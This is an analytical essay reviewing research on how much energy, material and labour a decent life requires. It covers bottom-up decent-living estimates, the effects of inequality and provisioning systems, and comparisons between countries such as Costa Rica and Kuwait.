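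Evidence of true saturation is more robust to changes in the size of the scale's steps than evidence of diminishing returns. If the whole distribution of answers is the same at $100,000 as at $200,000, resizing the steps leaves the two groups equal. An improvement could then be hidden only if people who give the same answer differ in wellbeing, or if the two groups use the scale differently. A flat average isn't enough, because it can hide gains for some people and losses for others.

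### Telling a ceiling from saturation

Several checks can distinguish a real plateau from one produced by the scale. Researchers can count how many people or countries are at the top of the scale, repeat the study with a measure that leaves more room at the top, or change the scale's limits and see whether the bend moves with them. They can also look at people far below the top, because the ceiling can't be limiting their answers.

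Some of the energy plateaus do badly on these checks. Access to electricity is at 100% throughout the rich world, and a household with one light bulb counts as much as one with a heat pump, so the plateau shows little more than that everyone is connected. Pasternak's bend at 4,000 kWh also looks less convincing. It remained when he left income out of the HDI, which left life expectancy and education, then measured by adult literacy and school enrolment. Literacy in rich countries was already close to 100%, so the education half had little room to rise, and only life expectancy independently supports the bend.

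Infant mortality also has a limit, at zero, but the plateau it produces is real rather than a product of the measuring scale. A country where two babies in a thousand die has almost no infant deaths left to prevent, however much more energy it uses. Still, preventing infant deaths is only one of the things people use energy for.

Life expectancy has no maximum value, so the scale can't explain its plateau, and the limit of the human body doesn't seem to explain it either. Life expectancy in Hong Kong reached 85.5 years in 2023, more than two years above Norway's, although Hong Kong's income is much lower. The richest 1% of American men can expect to reach 87 if they live to 40. So people in most rich countries could live longer than they do. Hong Kong's lead also suggests that a shortage of money isn't what keeps Norwegians from living longer.

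Killingsworth's finer measure showed that the $75,000 happiness plateau was largely a ceiling effect. The least happy 15 to 20% are an exception. In the 2023 joint reanalysis, their happiness almost stops rising above $100,000. They are far from the top of the scale, and changing the spacing between its points can't turn a flat line into a rising one. Unless richer unhappy people use the scale differently from poorer ones, this is the nearest thing to true saturation in the happiness data.

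## The energy, materials and labour of a decent life

Researchers can also estimate how much energy a good life takes by listing what a person needs and adding up the energy each item requires. This bottom-up method doesn't use a wellbeing scale, so ceiling effects can't distort it, and it doesn't take today's inequality and waste for granted. Its results depend heavily on what the list includes.

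### Adding up a list

Most recent studies start from the decent living standards that the energy researchers Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min proposed in 2018. The standards cover food, housing, hygiene, clothing, health care, education, communication and transport. An item belongs on the list if it meets at least one basic need, doesn't stop other people from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet the need or the way people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

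The standards fill a gap in other measures of development. Indices like the Human Development Index (HDI) reveal too little about the means of wellbeing, according to *About Decent Living Standards* (2018), a page from IIASA, an Austrian research institute that works on the subject. A country's HDI doesn't show how many homes lack a flush toilet or a clean stove, so nobody can use it to estimate what supplying them would take.

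For each item, the calculation is a multiplication:

energy per person = amount per person × energy per unit

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues set each amount at a level they considered sufficient and took the energy per unit from the most efficient technology available. They included the energy needed to make things as well as to run them.

Lighting is a simple example. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow 10 square metres of living space per person, plus 20 square metres per household for a kitchen and bathroom, which comes to 15 square metres each in a household of four. They assume that people light a third of this space, or 5 square metres each, for six hours a day at 125 lumens per square metre. Highly efficient LEDs can produce those 625 lumens with 4.2 watts, which adds up to 0.033 GJ per person a year. Including the energy used to make the lamps brings the total to 0.036 GJ.

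Some of the other items work out as follows:

| Item | Amount per person | Energy per unit | GJ per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing and supplying food | 2,000–2,150 kcal a day | 3 kJ per kcal | 2.2–2.4 |
| Heating and cooling the home | 15 square metres | 20–60 MJ per square metre a year | 0.3–0.9 |
| Hot water | 20 litres a day | 96–220 kJ per litre | 0.7–1.6 |
| New clothes | 4 kg a year | 100 MJ per kg | 0.4 |
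| Travel, including vehicles and roads | 5,000–15,000 km a year | depends on the mode | 2.1–5.4 |

Heating water takes more energy in Canada than in Burkina Faso because the water starts out colder. People in thinly populated countries also have to travel further to reach jobs and services.

On average, food and transport take about 3 GJ each, and housing, health care and hygiene about 1.5 GJ each. Clothing, education and communication together take nearly 2 GJ. The remaining 3 GJ goes to shops, freight and the building of power supplies.

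The total energy needed for a decent life is between 13 and 18.4 GJ of final energy per person a year, depending on the country, with a world average of 15.3. This average is equivalent to a steady flow of about 485 watts, nearly five times the energy in the food each person would eat. The whole world would need 149 EJ in 2050, about a third of the 426 EJ of final energy it consumed in 2022.

This would provide a modest modern life. Four people would share a 60-square-metre home, kept at around 20 °C all year, with a cooker, a fridge-freezer, a washing machine and one laptop. Everyone over ten would have a phone, and everyone could take a short hot shower each day. Schools would teach everyone from 5 to 19, and hospitals would treat everyone who needed care. People would travel mostly by public transport, by bike or on foot, and sometimes by car or plane.

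### How far the estimate moves

Each assumption behind the 15.3 GJ is defensible, but all of them together describe a world very different from ours. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues therefore tried relaxing them:

| Scenario | Main changes | GJ per person |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | – | 15.3 |
| Higher demand | Three people per household, 80% more floor space, twice as much water, more meat, driving and flying | 24 |
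| Less advanced technology | Homes need about four times as much energy for heating and cooling, and vehicles need twice as much | 26 |
| Both | – | 40 |

The two sets of changes multiply each other, since a bigger house takes more energy to heat and a worse boiler increases the energy needed for every extra square metre. Higher demand alone raises the total by a factor of 1.6, less advanced technology alone by 1.7, and both together by 2.6. Even the 40 GJ scenario is fairly ambitious by present standards, since its homes have only 27 square metres per person and it uses three quarters of today's average final energy.

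A later version of the model estimates how much energy decent living would take with the technology people use now. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025) use its results in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed*. The estimates range from 17 to 30 GJ, with an average of 22. The world's average footprint was 55 GJ in 2015, so present technology could provide decent living standards for everyone with about 40% of that energy, if everyone got an equal share. India's footprint was only 17 GJ, less than the 20.5 GJ it would need, so it would need either more energy or better technology, however fairly it distributed what it has.

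### Other energy estimates

In 1985, Goldemberg and colleagues published an early bottom-up estimate of one kilowatt per person. They added up the energy used in homes, commercial buildings, transport, manufacturing and farming, and got just over 30 GJ of final energy a year. Their list had no computers or mobile phones, but it also assumed 1980s technology.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues compare their estimate with two others. In 2019, Rao and colleagues estimated the energy needed for decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa. In 2018, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a global scenario with low energy demand. Its purpose was to limit global warming to 1.5 °C rather than to find a minimum.

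| | Millward-Hopkins and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | Grubler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space per person (square metres) | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Travel per person (km a year) | 4,900–15,000 | 10,000 | 9,500–17,100 |
| Energy for travel (GJ) | 2.1–5.4 | 4.5–12 | 1.5–10.7 |
| Total final energy (GJ) | 13–18.4 | 11.4–26 | 20–50 |

The first two studies assume identical homes and similar travel distances, yet travel takes about twice as much energy in Rao's estimate. Most of that difference comes from how efficient and how full the vehicles are.

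In *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) estimated that a decent life for everyone would require 156 EJ a year after 2040, or about 17 GJ per person for a population of nine billion. Requirements differ between countries by up to a factor of four because of climate, diets, urbanisation and transport infrastructure. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found a factor of only 1.4 in their central estimate, because they assumed that every country has the same advanced technology.

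Kikstra and colleagues also estimated that building the missing homes, roads and other infrastructure for everyone by 2040 would take about 290 EJ of energy. Spread over twenty years, this is 14.5 EJ a year, or roughly 3% of the world's current final energy consumption. Most of this energy would go into housing, while transport would be the largest use of energy each year afterwards.

Researchers often report these results as shares of different totals, which can be confusing. The 156 EJ is 37% of the final energy the world consumed in 2022. In Carbon Brief's *Energy needed to eradicate poverty compatible with climate goals*, the same research team puts it at roughly a quarter of the demand projected for mid-century, which is much higher than today's. A 2025 study led by Jarmo Kikstra used a new model to compare energy scenarios, and IIASA summarises its result as about a third of global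 energy.

These estimates are all well below the thresholds that researchers derive from national data. Jackson and colleagues' 58 to 74 GJ of primary energy, for example, is about 40 to 51 GJ of final energy at the world's average ratio of final to primary energy. The lists exclude the luxuries, waste and old equipment that national averages include, but they also mostly exclude courts, laboratories and armies.

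### Materials, land and water

Material requirements are measured with two figures, one for the initial stock and one for what must be supplied each year. A house takes many tonnes of concrete and brick to build, then a little each year for upkeep. Food and fuel are used up and must be supplied again every year.

*Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly flow for 176 countries by tracing each product on the list back to the raw materials, farmland and water that go into it. Its "efficient" scenario uses low-carbon electricity, halves the amount of meat and replaces a quarter of private motor travel with active travel such as cycling. The world averages below are the study's totals divided by the 2015 world population of 7.3 billion.

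| Per person per year | 2015 technology, range between countries | 2015 technology, world average | Efficient scenario, range | Efficient scenario, world average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (tonnes) | 3–16 | 4.8 | 2–5 | 3.3 |
| Farmland in use (square metres) | 1,430–7,970 | 3,000 | 1,424–6,615 | 2,700 |
| Water (cubic metres) | 98–334 | 208 | 98–328 | 200 |

For comparison, the world's material footprint in 2019 was 12 tonnes per person, according to the 2025 paper by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues.

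Much of the material is fuel. Worldwide, electricity accounts for about a third of the materials. South Africa has the highest material requirement, 16 tonnes, and electricity accounts for three quarters of it because the country burns so much coal. Under the efficient scenario, its requirement falls by 76%, to about 4 tonnes, although people get the same housing and travel just as far.

Most of the water needed for a decent life goes to farming. The 50 litres a day that each person uses at home add up to 18 cubic metres a year, less than a tenth of the average requirement. Halving meat consumption saves a lot of land in some countries, up to 32% in Zimbabwe, but it slightly increases water use in 32 countries because people eat more rice and other crops that need a lot of water.

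These figures are probably somewhat too low. Vélez-Henao and colleagues count school and hospital buildings but not the desks or medical instruments inside them, and they leave out the servers and networks that phones and laptops depend on.

The stock of materials that has to be built once weighs much more than the materials used each year. *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally* (Streeck, Vélez-Henao and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average stock of 38 tonnes per person, ranging from 26 tonnes in Bangladesh to 63 in Estonia. Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate 26 to 29 tonnes, and an earlier study estimated 43. Shelter makes up the largest part of the stock, and building in wood would cut the average by 37%.

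To keep a stock constant, people must replace what wears out:

yearly replacement = stock / average lifetime

If the 38 tonnes lasted 50 years on average, replacing them would take about 0.8 tonnes of finished materials a year. So once everyone has a decent home and roads, most of the yearly flow goes to other things, such as food and energy.

The world already has far more than 38 tonnes of material per person. Streeck and colleagues estimate that buildings, infrastructure and machines contained 710 billion tonnes in 2015, or about 97 tonnes per person, not counting the gravel under roads. Only 27% of it served decent living standards. Extending those standards to everyone who lacked them would have taken another 82 billion tonnes, an increase of 12%. At recent construction rates, this would take until about 2030 if all construction went towards it.

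That condition is hard to meet, because no country has developed by building only necessities. In the countries that now come close to providing decent living standards for all, the total stock averages 177 tonnes per person, nearly five times the 38 tonnes. If poorer countries reached the same level, the world's stock would double. Some of the difference is luxury, such as second homes and very large houses. But Streeck and colleagues' category of stocks "beyond" decent living also includes dams, harbours and office buildings, which a society may need.

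Sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, had only 19 tonnes of material per person for all purposes in 2015, about half of what decent living standards alone require there. Converting existing buildings, for example turning offices into schools, could close only about 20% of the gap, so most of what is missing would have to be new.

### The work that a decent life takes

A decent life also takes other people's working time. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) estimates how much, using Britain in 2012 as an example.

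The researchers used input-output analysis, which starts from spending rather than from a list of items multiplied by energy per unit. Input-output tables record how much each industry in each region buys from every other industry. When a British family buys a washing machine, researchers can use the tables to trace the money to the factory, then to the steelworks, then to the mine, adding up the hours of paid work at every step. They can add up energy and materials in the same way.

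McElroy and O'Neill compared two budgets with actual British spending. The "decent living" budget covers only the items on Rao and Min's list. The "good life" budget follows the Minimum Income Standard, which is based on discussions among groups of British residents about what nobody in the country should have to live without. It includes furniture, occasional meals out and travel within Britain. McElroy and O'Neill added universities, government apart from defence, and the replacement of worn-out buildings and machines.

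| | Hours of work per week | Energy per person (GJ a year) | Materials per person (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living | 26.4 | 89 | 5.7 |
| Good life | 52.8 | 165 | 11.5 |
| Actual British consumption, 2012 | 67.9 | 255 | 12.6 |

The hours are the length of the working week needed if people worked for 80% of the years between 15 and 64 and took 5.6 weeks of holiday a year. They include work done abroad, which made up 59% of the labour used to produce what Britain consumed in 2012.

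The world as a whole can't import labour. People worldwide worked an average of 37.3 hours a week in 2012, and 29% less work would have been enough to give everyone the decent living budget. The good life budget, which the British considered a minimum, would have taken 42% more work than people did, at least with British supply chains. That would have exceeded the 48-hour weekly limit in British law.

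The labour constraint is looser than it looks. Agriculture accounts for about 45% of the hours in the decent living budget, much of it probably on farms abroad with little machinery. Tractors would replace a lot of that labour but use more energy. The study also holds technology fixed at its 2012 level. McElroy and O'Neill suggest modelling improvements such as artificial intelligence in future work, which could greatly reduce the hours. However, they count only paid work, and a decent life also depends on unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care.

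McElroy and O'Neill's working hours are higher than some famous predictions. The economist John Maynard Keynes expected in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. In 1912, the Austrian writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus proposed that society could meet everyone's basic needs if each person worked 35 hours a week for 12 years, which is about 12 hours a week in McElroy and O'Neill's units. But his plan didn't have to provide modern health care, computers or household appliances. People have used much of the gain in productivity since then to meet a longer list of needs, and that list may keep growing.

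### Why the British energy figure is so high

McElroy and O'Neill's estimate of 89 GJ is nearly six times the 15.3 GJ estimated by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, although both studies follow Rao and Min's list. McElroy and O'Neill attribute the gap to British supply chains and to their method, which captures indirect energy use that bottom-up studies can miss.

Their material figure suggests that missing items aren't the main reason. It is 5.7 tonnes, only slightly above the 4.8 tonnes that follow from Vélez-Henao and colleagues' total. If bottom-up studies were missing most of the supply chain, the material estimates should be far apart too.

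Energy accounting probably explains part of the gap. The main text of the British study doesn't specify whether its figures are for primary or final energy, but its footprint for India is 33 GJ, nearly twice the 17 GJ of final energy in the 2025 paper by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues. At the same ratio, the decent living budget of 89 GJ would be about 46 GJ of final energy, close to the 40 GJ that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found with higher demand and less advanced technology. This comparison is rough, because the ratio may be different for Britain.

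The budget also scales down household heating and petrol in proportion to everything else, rather than using the amount a small, well-insulated home would need. It therefore reflects the consumption of poorer people in Britain in 2012, while the bottom-up studies assume a world rebuilt to use less energy. The British figure is a better guide to what a person needs this year, though the lower figures are more relevant to what is possible in the long run.

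### Thirty per cent of current resources

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all*, use the bottom-up literature to argue that ending poverty doesn't require much more total production. They estimate that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and resources the world uses now. If the same population lived as people in rich countries do today, it would use 3.1 times as much energy and 2.5 times as much material as the world does now.

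The 30% depends on assumptions about distribution and technology, as Hickel and Sullivan note. The table applies three of the estimates above to 8.5 billion people and compares them with the 426 EJ of final energy that the world consumed in 2022:

| Assumption | GJ per person | Total (EJ) | Share of 2022 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available technology | 15.3 | 130 | 31% |
| Current technology | 22 | 187 | 44% |
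| Higher demand and less advanced technology | 40 | 340 | 80% |

The 30% figure therefore applies to a world with excellent technology where nobody uses much more than they need. With today's technology, the share is closer to half.

Hickel and Sullivan want the 70% left after providing decent living standards to be available for extra consumption, science, recreation and "public luxury". This partly answers the objection that the standards leave out research and culture, since both could draw on that 70%. But some of what the standards leave out, such as courts and the replacement of worn-out machinery, is needed to provide what they include, so the energy and materials it uses should be counted in the 30%.

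Hickel and Sullivan also argue that growth alone may not supply the necessities. Between 1985 and 1998, income per person in Indonesia rose by 66%, but the share of people who couldn't afford a basic basket of food, clothing and shelter rose from 23% to 71%, because the price of the basket rose faster than incomes. They therefore make their estimate conditional on public services and economic planning. Energy calculations can't show whether planning would provide these goods with as little energy and material as assumed in the models.

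### What the estimates leave out

The lists describe the conditions for wellbeing but don't measure it. Rao and Min call the standards "instrumental (but not sufficient)" for wellbeing. Someone can have every item and still be lonely or in pain. No population lives with exactly these goods and this technology, so researchers can't check how long people with them would live or how satisfied they would be. The happiness surveys suggest most such people would still feel somewhat better with more.

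Researchers disagree about whether the list is a decent minimum. McElroy and O'Neill point out that, read literally, it provides no beds, cutlery, toys or chairs, and cuts British health spending to 18% of its actual level. People might survive, they write, but "their life does not seem very decent". Rao and Min reply in effect that the British standard reflects what people in one rich country are used to rather than what all humans need. They are probably right about restaurant meals, but beds are not particular to Britain, and leaving them out looks more like an oversight than a judgment about human needs.

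Oversights like this tend to lower the estimates. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that someone listing essential items is more likely to forget one than to count one twice, and more likely to cut a supply chain short than to make it too long.

Government, public safety, universities, child care, insurance and investment are the largest omissions. When McElroy and O'Neill add these to the decent living budget, the working week rises from 26.4 to 47.6 hours. They don't do the same calculation for energy, but their good life budget includes most of these items and requires 1.85 times as much energy as the decent living budget. Applying that ratio to the bottom-up estimates gives about 28 GJ with the best technology and 41 GJ with current technology.

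These adjusted figures are rough. They may be too high, because Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' list already includes laptops and more years of school than the British decent living budget, and because the good life budget includes holidays as well as government. They may also be too low, because neither British budget includes defence. Still, 28 to 41 GJ is a more realistic range than 15 GJ for a society that could maintain itself, and it is below the current world average of 53 GJ.

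*Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) maps 96 studies that use the standards. The literature generally finds that providing decent living for everyone would take less energy and cause fewer emissions than consumption above that level does. Of the needs studied, researchers understand transport least, and their estimates for it vary the most.

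The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than the number 96 suggests, because they use the same list and often share data and authors. Rao helped write the list, the 2020 energy study and the 2026 review. If the list omits something essential, most of the studies omit it too. Independent lists, such as the Minimum Income Standards compiled in other countries, would be a better test.

The resources needed to maintain complex industry are the hardest to estimate. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow 3 GJ for making a laptop, but this includes little of the research and design behind its chips. That research and design takes about as much work for ten million buyers as for a billion. If eight billion people had modest laptops, each person's share of the work would be very small. A much smaller population, or one that replaced its laptops far less often, would have to put more of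 this work into each laptop or accept slower progress.

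## Why some countries do well on little

In 2023, people in Costa Rica could expect to live slightly longer than people in Kuwait, on less than half the income. UNDP's figures for that year include another pair of countries with almost equal incomes but a gap of 14 years in life expectancy:

| | Income per person | Life expectancy | Average schooling of adults | HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | $23,417 | 80.8 years | 8.8 years | 0.833 |
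| Kuwait | $56,612 | 80.4 years | 7.6 years | 0.852 |
| Sri Lanka | $12,616 | 77.5 years | 10.8 years | 0.776 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $12,762 | 63.7 years | 8.3 years | 0.674 |

Kuwait's higher HDI comes entirely from income. On health and education alone, the formula gives Costa Rica 0.84 and Kuwait 0.80.

Kuwait also uses several times as much energy per person as Costa Rica in territorial statistics. These include the energy used by Kuwait's oil industry, so the gap would probably be smaller in a consumption-based footprint.

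### Provisioning systems

Ecological economists attribute such differences largely to provisioning systems, the institutions and infrastructure through which societies use resources to meet people's needs. *A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes physical systems, such as transport networks and technologies, from social ones, such as governments, communities and markets. Railways and highways, for example, both get people to work but use very different amounts of resources.

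*A Framework for Decoupling Human Need Satisfaction From Energy Use* (Brand-Correa and Steinberger, 2017) describes two ways for a country to save energy, together called "double decoupling". The country can use less energy to provide each energy service, such as heating or transport, or use less of the service to meet each need. For example, a commuter who drives 20 km to work in a petrol car that uses 2.4 MJ per km needs 48 MJ for the trip. An electric car that uses 0.7 MJ per km would cut this to 14 MJ. If the town also had a suitable job 10 km from the commuter's home, the trip would take 7 MJ.

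### Which factors change the energy a country needs

Vogel, Steinberger and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-economic conditions for satisfying human needs at low energy use*, tested which features of a provisioning system help countries meet human needs with little energy. They used data from around 2012 on 106 countries with about 90% of the world's people. Only 29 of the countries sufficiently met all six needs in the study, and each used at least 54 GJ of final energy per person a year. On the average trend, a country could meet all six at 60 GJ, but 30% of the countries that used more than 60 GJ still missed at least one.

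To see whether a factor such as good public services changes the link between energy and needs, they fitted this equation:

need satisfaction = a + b₁ × energy + b₂ × factor + b₃ × (energy × factor)

Energy use is measured on a logarithmic scale, and need satisfaction on a scale that allows for saturation. All variables are then expressed in standard deviations from the average. The benefit of a one-standard-deviation increase in logged energy use is b₁ + b₃ × factor, so it can differ between countries with good and bad services.

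Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 0, b₁ is 0.5, b₂ is 0.3 and b₃ is −0.2. A country with average services must then use 0.6 steps more energy than average to reach a need satisfaction of 0.3. A country whose services are one step better reaches the same level with average energy use. Each further step of energy raises its need satisfaction by only 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the other country, so its need satisfaction depends less on energy use.

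Seven factors were associated with higher need satisfaction at a given level of energy use: good public services, democracy, income equality, access to electricity, access to clean fuels, good trade and transport infrastructure, and public funding of health care. Economic growth and "extractivism", the share of national income that comes from natural resources such as oil and minerals, were associated with lower need satisfaction. Foreign investment and trade had no consistent association with it.

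Vogel and colleagues then put three of the factors into one equation together with energy, this time without the interaction terms. The table gives the coefficients that were statistically significant:

| Need | Sufficient level | Energy | Public services | Income equality | Extractivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy life expectancy | 65 years | 0.31 | 0.34 | – | −0.30 |
| Enough food | 95% of people | 0.54 | – | 0.23 | – |
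| Improved drinking water | 95% of people | 0.43 | 0.24 | – | −0.29 |
| Improved sanitation | 95% of people | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| Education index | 75 out of 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Income of $3.20 a day | Average shortfall of 5% or less | 0.64 | – | 0.20 | −0.19 |

Energy use is still the strongest predictor of how well each need is met, except for healthy life expectancy, which public services predict slightly better. Some of the other links are nearly automatic. For instance, at a given average income, a more equal country will have fewer people living on less than $3.20 a day.

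The equations predict that a country with better public services, more equal incomes and less extractivism than 90% of countries could meet all six needs on 27 GJ or less. The 27 GJ comes from Grubler and colleagues' low-demand scenario, which limits warming without removing carbon dioxide from the air. It is therefore a limit on how much clean energy the world could supply in time, and cheaper clean energy would raise it.

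No actual country resembles this projection. Belgium meets all three conditions, and Austria, Germany and Switzerland come close, but all four use far more energy. Most countries below 27 GJ don't meet even one of the six needs. The projection holds only if Belgian institutions would do as much good in a country with a fraction of Belgium's energy. Vogel and colleagues found that most factors matter more at low energy use, which is encouraging. The bottom-up studies are better evidence that so little energy can be enough. They arrive at similar amounts without using national statistics.

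The finding about economic growth is weaker than the rest. The study measures growth between 2010 and 2012, when much of Europe was in or near recession and many middle-income countries were growing fast. European countries had met these needs decades earlier. A negative link between growth and need satisfaction could therefore just mean that countries with more catching up to do were growing faster. The study found no significant link at low energy use.

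### How inequality raises the average

The more unequal a country is, the more energy it has to use per person before its poorest people have enough. Researchers often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone uses the same amount of energy and approaches 1 if one person uses all of it.

The 2025 paper by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculates the average a country needs for its poorest tenth to reach the minimum. Its multipliers fit a simple formula, where G is the Gini coefficient of energy use:

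average needed = minimum × (1 + G) / (1 − G)

With their world average minimum of 22 GJ, which assumes current technology, this gives:

| Gini coefficient | Multiplier | Average needed (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 33 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 44 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 66 |

India has a Gini coefficient of 0.3. This inequality raises the average energy it needs per person from 20.5 to 38 GJ, more than twice its footprint. With current inequality within countries, the world needs an average of 43 GJ per person, which is below its footprint of 55 GJ. There would be enough for everyone if energy were distributed differently between countries, even if no country became more equal.

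Of the 119 countries in the study, 59 currently fall short. Fourteen of them, including Brazil and South Africa, could close the gap by reducing their Gini coefficient to 0.2, roughly Norway's level. The other 45 would still have too little energy. Energy use per person has fallen since 1990 in 20 of the 59, and it has grown about four times as fast in countries with a surplus as in countries with a shortfall. If these trends continue, 18% of countries will still fall short in 2100.

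*Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, by Joel Millward-Hopkins (2022), starts from the goods people use. It keeps the poorest at decent living standards and gives richer people more floor space, hot water, driving and flying. It bases the extra amounts on surveys that asked what the highest earners should make compared with unskilled workers. The typical answer was two to three times as much in Scandinavia, about seven times in Germany and the United States, and over ten times in Taiwan and South Korea.

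In countries with a high tolerance for inequality, this "fair" scenario gives someone in the top 1% a home with 120 square metres per person, compared with 15 for someone in the poorest tenth. A "fairly large" scenario widens the gaps until they are closer to today's income inequality. The world totals for 2050 are:

| Scenario | Final energy (EJ) | GJ per person |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living for all, best technology, 8.5 billion people | 125 | 15 |
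| The same with 10 billion people | 148 | 15 |
| The same with current technology | 183 | 22 |
| Fair inequality | 175 | 21 |
| Fair inequality plus a super-rich 1% | 197 | 23 |
| Fairly large inequality | 269 | 32 |
| Fairly large inequality, current technology and 10 billion people | 460 | 46 |

Even inequality that the public considers fair raises energy use more than 1.5 billion extra people would. The super-rich 1%, at about 300 GJ each, use as much energy as 1.7 billion people need for decent living. But the surveys of what the public considers fair covered only 39 of the model's 120 countries, and the model assigns a middling value to the rest, which are mostly in Africa and Asia. The model also includes no inequality between countries beyond what climate and distance require, so these totals describe a world much more equal than ours.

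Calling all of this energy "required" is a little misleading, because the extra goes to people above the minimum, who presumably get something from it. A government can also help the poorest directly, with free clinics or cheap electricity for small users, without waiting for everyone's consumption to rise. Costa Ricans live long lives even though their incomes are very unequal by world standards. This fits Vogel and colleagues' finding that income equality had no significant link with healthy life expectancy once they accounted for public services.

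### Countries within environmental limits

O'Neill and colleagues asked whether any country provides a good life at a level of resource use that everyone could share. They took global limits on environmental pressures such as carbon emissions, fertiliser use and freshwater use, and divided each by the world's population to get a fair share per person. They then compared nearly 150 countries against seven of these per-person limits and eleven social goals, ranging from nutrition to democracy and life satisfaction.

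No country did well on both social goals and environmental limits. Austria, Germany and the Netherlands met all eleven social goals, but 35 countries met at most one. Sixteen countries stayed within all seven environmental limits. The United States met nine social goals and exceeded every limit, while Sri Lanka met three and exceeded none. Vietnam came closest, meeting six goals and exceeding only the carbon limit.

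The study concludes that everyone could probably have enough food, sanitation, electricity and income to escape extreme poverty without going much beyond the limits. Countries near the threshold for goals such as secondary education, democracy and life satisfaction typically use two to six times their fair share. Except for education, however, these goals are only loosely tied to resource use. Rich democracies burn a lot of fuel, but not because voting requires it. The two-to-six range therefore reflects how much the countries that are currently democratic and satisfied use, more than how much democracy or satisfaction requires.

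Exceeding these limits is also different from using a lot of energy. A country that replaced its coal plants with solar panels could get back within the carbon limit while using the same amount of energy.

Later updates had similar results. *The social shortfall and ecological overshoot of nations* (Fanning, O'Neill and Hickel, 2022) covered 1992 to 2015 and found that countries tend to exceed environmental limits faster than they reach social goals. In a post about that study, *Charting the social shortfall and ecological overshoot of nations*, Fanning and colleagues write that for at least 30 years no country has met its residents' basic needs within those limits.

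In *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, Fanning and Raworth (2025) track global trends with a revised set of measures. The share of people who fall short on the median social measure dropped from 47% in 2000 to 35% in 2022. Over the same period, the median environmental pressure rose from 75% to 96% above its limit. The richest fifth of countries, with 15% of the world's people, cause more than 40% of this excess pressure.

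### Small-scale societies

National averages can hide communities that live very differently. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,966 people, many of them Indigenous, at 19 sites around the world. They live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, although most sites had an estimated cash income below $1,000 per person a year. In the Gallup poll used for comparison, only countries with a national income above $40,000 per person averaged more than 7.

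The results varied a great deal between sites:

| Site | Estimated income per person | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 |
| Riverside communities, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 |
| Tibetans, China | $3,149 | 7.9 |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | $141 | 6.3 |
| Mongolians, China | $4,376 | 5.3 |
| Farmers, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 |

Richer people, and people at richer sites, still tended to be somewhat more satisfied. But household wealth alone explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction between individuals, while a model that also included their village explained 35%. Something about the villages other than wealth seems to matter a lot, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support, trust and contact with nature.

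The 19 sites stand out much less from rich countries when the comparison uses the latest World Values Survey instead of Gallup's data. Like the survey of the sites, the World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are, while Gallup uses a ladder question. Satisfaction questions tend to produce higher answers, especially in poor countries. National averages in the World Values Survey were a full point higher than Gallup's for the same countries and had no significant link with income.

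The income figures are also rough. Fieldworkers counted about ten kinds of bought goods per household, such as machetes and motorbikes, and the researchers treated their total value as a year's income. This leaves out home-grown food, livestock and firewood. An earlier study of similar communities found that cash from wages and business was $505 per adult, but total income was $1,852 including what people grew and gathered. These communities therefore have more resources than their cash incomes indicate. The survey didn't measure their energy use.

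Other field studies give mixed results. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites work in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high wellbeing. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral and warns that people express happiness differently across cultures.

Satisfaction is also only one part of a good life. Some of these communities struggle to meet basic health needs, and a satisfied parent may still lose a child to a disease that a clinic could treat. The survey is good evidence that people can be content without much money, but it doesn't show that more resources wouldn't help them.

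### Climate, history and borrowed medicine

Costa Rica uses little energy partly because of its climate. Most of its people live in mild highlands and need little heating or cooling, while Kuwaitis need air conditioning for much of the year and get most of their drinking water by desalinating seawater. Vogel and colleagues didn't adjust for climate. But in the 2025 paper by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, the minimum energy for a decent life ranges only from 17 to 30 GJ, and climate and travel distances cause most of that range. Climate can therefore explain part of a large gap in energy use between two countries, but probably not most of it.

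Migration also distorts the comparison. About two thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, mostly workers who had to be healthy to get a visa and who often go home when they grow old or ill. This probably raises Kuwait's life expectancy above what its provisioning alone would produce, so correcting for it would strengthen the case for Costa Rica.

History is a more serious problem, because countries with good public services also tend to have equal incomes and little extractivism, and many have had stable governments for generations. Vogel and colleagues accept that their factors may partly be proxies for something else, and they make no causal claims. Their measure of public services relies on the judgments of experts and residents, who may rate a government more highly because its people are healthy. A single year of data can't separate these explanations.

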